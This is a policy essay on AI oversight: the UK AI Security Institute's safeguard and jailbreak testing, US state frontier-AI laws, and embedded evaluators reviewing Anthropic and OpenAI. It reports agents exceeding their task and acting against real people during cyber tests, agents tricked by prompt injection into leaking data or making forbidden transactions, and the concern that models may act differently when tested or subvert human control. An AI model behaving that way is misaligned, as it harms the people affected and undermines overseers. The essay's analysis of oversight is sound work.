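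The city has been slower to deal with human bias. The Pulitzer Center reported in June 2025 that the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from 2024, Groot Wassink told the city council that bias cannot be prevented because everyone has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application. Between 2021 and 2023 the city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, and since 2020 it had recorded only four whose description mentioned discrimination. Complaints offer little guidance on bias, however, because an applicant can seldom tell whether a caseworker would have treated somebody else differently.

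The letter also announced a more useful step, a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. If officials investigate only people who seem suspicious, they can't learn how common errors are among everyone else. Random checks would provide that baseline, which the city could use to test its caseworkers or train a better model. They would also subject some people to an investigation without any grounds for suspicion, which again raises the question of proportionality. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so it will not advise on the pilot.

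## The UK AI Security Institute: a government body that tests safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, by the UK's AI minister (Narayan, 2026), it employs over a hundred technical experts. Part of their job is to attack safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm, and to record how much work it takes to defeat them.

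### Access by agreement

Developers voluntarily let the institute test unreleased models. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, this arrangement does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents. Nor does it guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The institute is not a regulator, and because Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, it has no statutory power to demand a model, publish its results against a company's wishes or block a release.

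The weakness became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came to light two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

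On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. The interruption had lasted 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

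The American request was defensible, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can do damage if it leaks, and every extra tester is another place it could leak from. But Britain had no legal way to counter a request that another government made to two private companies.

On 19 October the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later, the MPs still listed access to models and the power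 to halt a deployment among ten gaps in the British system.

A legal right of access would help less than it seems to, because most of the companies that build advanced models are American or Chinese and, as the committee acknowledges, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If that condition conflicted with a request from Washington, a developer might launch late in Britain or not at all, which would disadvantage British users. Compulsion could also make companies less willing to share anything the law did not require. But the condition would at least let Britain refuse a model it had not been allowed to test.

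### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, a few months before the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).

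Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried instead about a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

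Kyle replied to the first kind of criticism in a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). He said that the name matched what the team had always focused on. Free speech and judgements about what is biased were not its main work, he said, and his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, for instance through a "fairness innovation challenge".

The claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with the institute's origins. When Rishi Sunak founded it as prime minister, he said it would explore all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent. But the institute continued to study social questions after 2025, publishing research on how AI persuades people and on how many Britons use it for emotional support.

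Dividing the work among public bodies is also defensible in principle. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, did a good job of measuring racial disparities in police facial recognition. But it tested products that the police already had, whereas the institute can examine a general-purpose model before millions of people use it, when faults are easiest to fix. Few other public bodies have that opportunity, so if the institute does not look for discrimination at that stage, the developer may be the only one able to.

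When the government renamed the institute, it also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). Such a partnership need not make the tests less strict, but it gives ministers a reason to hope for good results from a company that their own institute examines.

### How long the safeguards hold

The AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report was the institute's first public account of trends from two years of testing. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, though it did not use every method on every system. Its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

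In its safeguard tests, the institute's red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safety rules that works for many harmful requests, and record how much expert effort it takes to find one. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, said that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. This 42-fold increase fits the 40-fold difference that the institute reported between two models released six months apart.

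This is real progress, but it compares only two models, and the institute found such improvement only in the best-protected models and for certain kinds of malicious request. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting past those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. A company can therefore truthfully say that its safeguards are much stronger than last year's while they remain weak against, say, fraud. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

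More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability and jailbreak resistance, so differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation. He attributes the gains in resistance to engineering investment. If he is right, developers have to invest in safeguards deliberately and cannot count on a more capable model to be better protected.

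The capabilities that the safeguards have to contain are growing. In 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months. In May 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at five months, a finding the AI minister reported to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). At the newer rate, task length grows more than fivefold in a year, rather than nearly tripling.

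The institute also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore give defenders only about half a year before attackers can use a comparable open-weight model, whose safeguards are easier to break.

The institute also helped the security company Gray Swan run a public contest in 2025, in which anyone could try to make AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). For example, agents gave away data they should have protected or carried out forbidden financial transactions.

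### What a success rate measures

About 1 attempt in 30 succeeded in the contest, but that rate is not the chance that an agent will fail when someone attacks it. Suppose one participant fails 99 times and then finds an attack that works, for a success rate of 1%. If they then repeat that attack 100 times and it works every time, the rate rises to just over 50%, although the agent is no more vulnerable. An average over many participants also combines experts with people who try something once and give up.

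Zou and colleagues selected strong attacks from the contest and used them to test 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the target behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks are a better guide than the average to what a well-prepared attacker could do.

Even a very low attack success rate can be falsely reassuring. If a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, 50,000 attempts would produce an expected five successful attacks. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%.

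| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

If a safeguard fails about once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts will probably see no failures and might call it secure. An attacker who makes 50,000 attempts can expect about five successes and will almost certainly get at least one. Seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts gives reasonable confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the rate were that high, 50,000 attempts would succeed about 150 times.

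If the developer made the safeguard 40 times stronger, so that it failed once in 400,000 attempts, the chance that 50,000 attempts would produce a success would drop from 99.3% to 12%. The attacker would need 2 million attempts to get back to 99.3%, only slightly more than the public made in the contest. An attacker who can automate the attempts may therefore still break the stronger safeguard.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts may be much more likely to succeed than the first, but repeating one ineffective attack 50,000 times may achieve no more than trying it once. A developer can also suspend an account long before it reaches 50,000 attempts, although the attacker may have other accounts. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports who was attacking, what they knew, and how long they were allowed to continue.

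Hours of expert work are more useful because they measure the effort directly. If an expert costs £100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes costs about £17 and one that takes 7 hours costs £700. The higher price will put off someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly inconvenience a criminal group. A person without the skill might never succeed. Once someone has found the jailbreak, though, others can copy it for free until the developer fixes the fault.

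Safes have a similar rating, based on how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. A safe with a 30-minute rating can still be opened, but a guard who comes within half an hour should be in time. The rating is therefore worth little in a building without an alarm. With AI agents, the equivalent of the alarm is someone watching what they do, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

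### Who learns of a failure, and who acts

Until the Trends Report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public now sees more of these results, but mostly in aggregate. The institute says the report is not meant to compare specific models or developers. A hospital choosing a chatbot can learn that protection varies between companies, but not which company's model lasted 7 hours and which lasted 10 minutes.

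Keeping jailbreak techniques secret is sensible because attackers could use them. A table of developers and hours would seem to help attackers only by showing them which model to try first, which they can find out by experiment. The National Physical Laboratory named the makers of the facial recognition software it tested and published their error rates. The more likely obstacle to publishing such a table is that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, and a company that expects bad publicity can decline to send its next model.

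Parliament mostly hears the findings from ministers. In September 2026, for example, Narayan cited the five-month doubling time in a written statement about incidents in which AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. MPs can question ministers about such statements, and their committees can call witnesses, but MPs usually cannot check a claim about a particular model themselves.

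One of those incidents occurred in the institute's own cyber testing. In August it disclosed that agents had taken "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and redesigned some of them. It resumed most testing around the end of September. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but the incident shows that a public body testing dangerous abilities can put the public at risk, so someone needs to check its work too.

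Developers act on some of the institute's findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. OpenAI wrote the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Both are good examples of outside testing making a system more robust, but they are the companies' own accounts, and companies have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored.

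Nobody has told the companies what result would be good enough, and the first gap on the MPs' list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements and would rather help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. Narayan has told companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but they still judge for themselves what counts as adequate.

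In the same speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has the experts but no law for them to enforce.

MPs and peers have begun to press for a new oversight body. In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for one "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The business committee wants independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release and a power to stop deployment. It argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, which would leave the institute to supply the facts. Giving the institute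 both jobs would be simpler, but developers might then be more guarded with its testers, and it would have to defend its rulings as well as its measurements.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest relying less on early access to frontier models. They propose that the institute help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. Much of this work would not depend on the White House, because British buyers could require it in their contracts. But it would protect only places that had bought a tested system, and a criminal looking for help with an attack can use any available model.

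## Frontier AI developers: safety laws and outside reviewers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide for themselves which severe risks to test for and which results would stop a release. The main developers publish these decisions in a safety framework. An EU code and laws in California, New York and Illinois now attach legal duties to these frameworks. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside reviewers work inside their companies.

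### How a company rule becomes a legal duty

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Its engineers set a rule that the model will be released only if expert testers spend 100 hours attacking its safeguards and fail to get past them. A manager in a hurry can waive this rule while it is internal, but once the company publishes it, outsiders can at least complain if the company breaks it.

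California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If the company released the model after 60 hours of testing, the state's attorney general could sue for a penalty.

But the company chose the 100 hours itself, and it can lower the number to 50 if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A California State Assembly analysis says the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Letting companies set their own standards rewards vagueness, because it is easier to show that 60 hours of testing breaks a promise of 100 hours than that it breaks a promise of "extensive testing."

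The law also covers only "catastrophic risk", which New York and Illinois define in almost the same words. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evaded the control of its developer or user. These laws would not cover a chatbot that gave a million people slightly wrong medical advice or one that discriminated against job applicants.

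### Four instruments compared

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET explains that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that follows the code is presumed to meet those duties. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

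Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on its risks and the measures against them, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation. The company must publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades developers on safety, notes that signatories must base their "go/no-go decisions" on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. The company therefore still decides how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office receives its reasoning.

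The American laws closely resemble one another. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
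|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main documents | Model Report to the AI Office | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted public audit |
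| Deadline for incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Rules for outside evaluations | No audit | No audit | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

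The European deadlines come from a summary by the law firm BCLP, and the Illinois penalties from Latham & Watkins. The EU's AI Act also covers more models because it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, these laws would not require the company to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is more useful, since officials might still have time to warn likely targets.

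The state laws do cover danger before release. Large developers must send officials a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. California also protects employees who report such dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped its whistleblower protections and compulsory audits during negotiations. The bill that the legislature first passed also banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not.

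The fines are small for the companies concerned. IAPP reports that New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final maximum for a first offence is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. The AI Act's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. A developer sued for breaking its own safety promises might lose more money from customers leaving than from fines, but that depends on whether its customers care.

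None of the three states can block a dangerous model. Under the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, since the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The European Commission has stronger powers. From August 2026 it could demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

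### The federal attempt to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the White House issued an executive order that IAPP says seeks to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York and Illinois completed their laws anyway. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

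The states have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois can do so only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

A good argument for national rules is that a model trained in California runs everywhere, so its dangers are not limited to one state. But overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave mainly voluntary promises, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

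### What an Illinois auditor can find

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

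The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may make the auditor work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements, describes any material departures from them and assesses the developer's internal controls.

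In the virus example, the auditor could report that the company stopped testing after 60 hours but would not have to say whether 100 hours was enough. The audit checks whether the company has a framework that addresses the ten topics on the legislature's list and whether it follows that framework. A company could therefore pass with a weak framework or fail over one missed step in a demanding one.

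The developer also chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. Financial auditing has the same problem, but accountants work under detailed professional rules and can lose their licence. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI, so the first audits will probably help to create them.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois officials also receive the redacted copy. The audit section gives them no right to unredacted reports, but the legislature apparently expected them to obtain some, because it exempted any in the state's possession from public records requests.

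### Reviewers inside the companies

Audits begin in 2028, but some outside reviewers are already at work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before release. But a dangerous model might do harm earlier, while the company is using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and testing the model alone cannot reveal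 these. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had let in a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

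Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, both of which it selected itself.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, on narrower terms, with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control over themselves or their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, with access rules that vary by task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as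 deception and manipulation.

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (usually a wait before a reviewer can take a job with the company). Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, an especially useful right that it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI denied it some records, Apollo could at least tell readers that the assessment had a gap.

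OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but says the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it, since the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

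Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking altogether. He argues that METR lacks the staff to check Anthropic and that any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

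He is right about authority, since a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors, and their agency can give it orders. The objection about social ties is harder to act on, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. Staff at a government agency would have some of the same friends. METR's published work is better evidence of whether it is independent than its social ties are, and it has criticised Anthropic in public.

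### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argues in published reports that its models pose little catastrophic risk. For example, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026.

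METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reason matters because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If a more capable successor had a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk would rise to 2.5%, or 1 in 40, even if the other two probabilities stayed the same. A developer that considers a model safe because its capabilities are limited therefore has to reassess that judgment for each new model.

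METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result from such methods is weak evidence. If 100 of 1,000 models were misaligned, and a set of tests passed 95% of the aligned models and 80% of the misaligned ones, 80 of the 935 models that passed would be misaligned. Passing would therefore lower the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 8.6%. If the tests passed just 5% of the misaligned models, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

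METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report and thought, based on them, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way to discover this. METR also tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found gaps. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

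### What to keep secret

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The security reason is easy to accept for the exact wording of a successful jailbreak, the location of model weights, or a list of actions that a monitor fails to record. Even then, delaying publication is often enough. For example, the company could disclose a gap in monitoring after closing it, when attackers can no longer use it.

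Other facts would help an attacker very little, such as how often monitoring missed something serious, whether executives overruled their safety staff, and how long testers spent on a model. These facts may embarrass a company or interest its competitors, but people need them to judge whether the company keeps its promises.

How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research is disputed. The figure matters because AI that builds better AI could improve too fast for safety work to keep up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two overall.

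METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a research speedup of 1.97 times. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.9, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The more precise wording probably would not have helped anyone attack a model.

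Reviewers can reduce the harm from redactions by saying whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version. They tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced them, which helps readers see where they have to trust METR. METR (2026) published the original review next to the updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

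The three state laws give developers wide discretion over what to redact. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The developer makes the initial decision about what is necessary, and the laws protect trade secrets to the same extent as security vulnerabilities.

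Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but these are exempt from public records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because so few companies are covered, readers may learn little about any of them. New York could improve on this without another vote in the legislature, because its new office can consider further reporting and publication requirements.

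A better rule would distinguish trade secrets from security risks. Companies could give regulators their trade secrets in full, since state officials are not competitors, and European market surveillance authorities already see confidential documents on high-risk systems. Only details that would help an attacker would need tighter limits. Companies might object that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and they would be right about the location of model weights. The objection is much weaker for a record of who approved a release, and would be weaker still for the names of the organizations that employ the experts on Europe's AI standards committee, which are also secret.

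### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it considered the model's hacking ability far greater than that of earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

This made sense as a security measure, because if everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started looking for flaws while hospitals and banks were still arranging access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports the company's caution. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

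The decision also let organisations on Anthropic's list repair their systems early, while a water company or foreign government outside it had to wait, even if it ran equally important software. Governments normally decide who gets scarce protection, and they have to answer to the people left out. Anthropic could choose on reasonable grounds and still have no duty to explain its choice to a hospital it left out.

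SB 53 was already in force. Giving a model to other organisations for their own use probably counts as deploying it, so the law would require a transparency report with a summary of the catastrophic risks and any general restrictions on use. But the law does not specify who should get access first, or let a regulator add organisations to those given access. A company that judged the same model safe enough for general release could have released it, provided it followed its own framework.

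The restriction gave defenders about two months' head start. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months may have been enough for a large software company, but a small hospital that patches its systems twice a year might not have patched them in that time. Anthropic's later choices also affected governments. For example, it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute.

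### Promises that a company can withdraw

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

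The February decision shows the main weakness of laws based on a company's own framework. A developer can remove a promise to pause without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. The attorney general can then enforce only the new version.

A serious argument for dropping such a promise is that if one developer stops alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. Amodei's answer is for developers to slow down together. In September he called on the whole industry to pace its work, and described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying that companies do. His proposal offers a way to end the race, but it does not refute the charge of racing, because Anthropic kept developing more capable models while it waited for others to agree.

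EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The proposal also depends on what happens after an evaluator finds a breach. If METR's six staff found that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down, they could publish that finding, subject to redactions. If the promise was in Anthropic's published framework, California could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. Otherwise, Anthropic would decide whether to stop.
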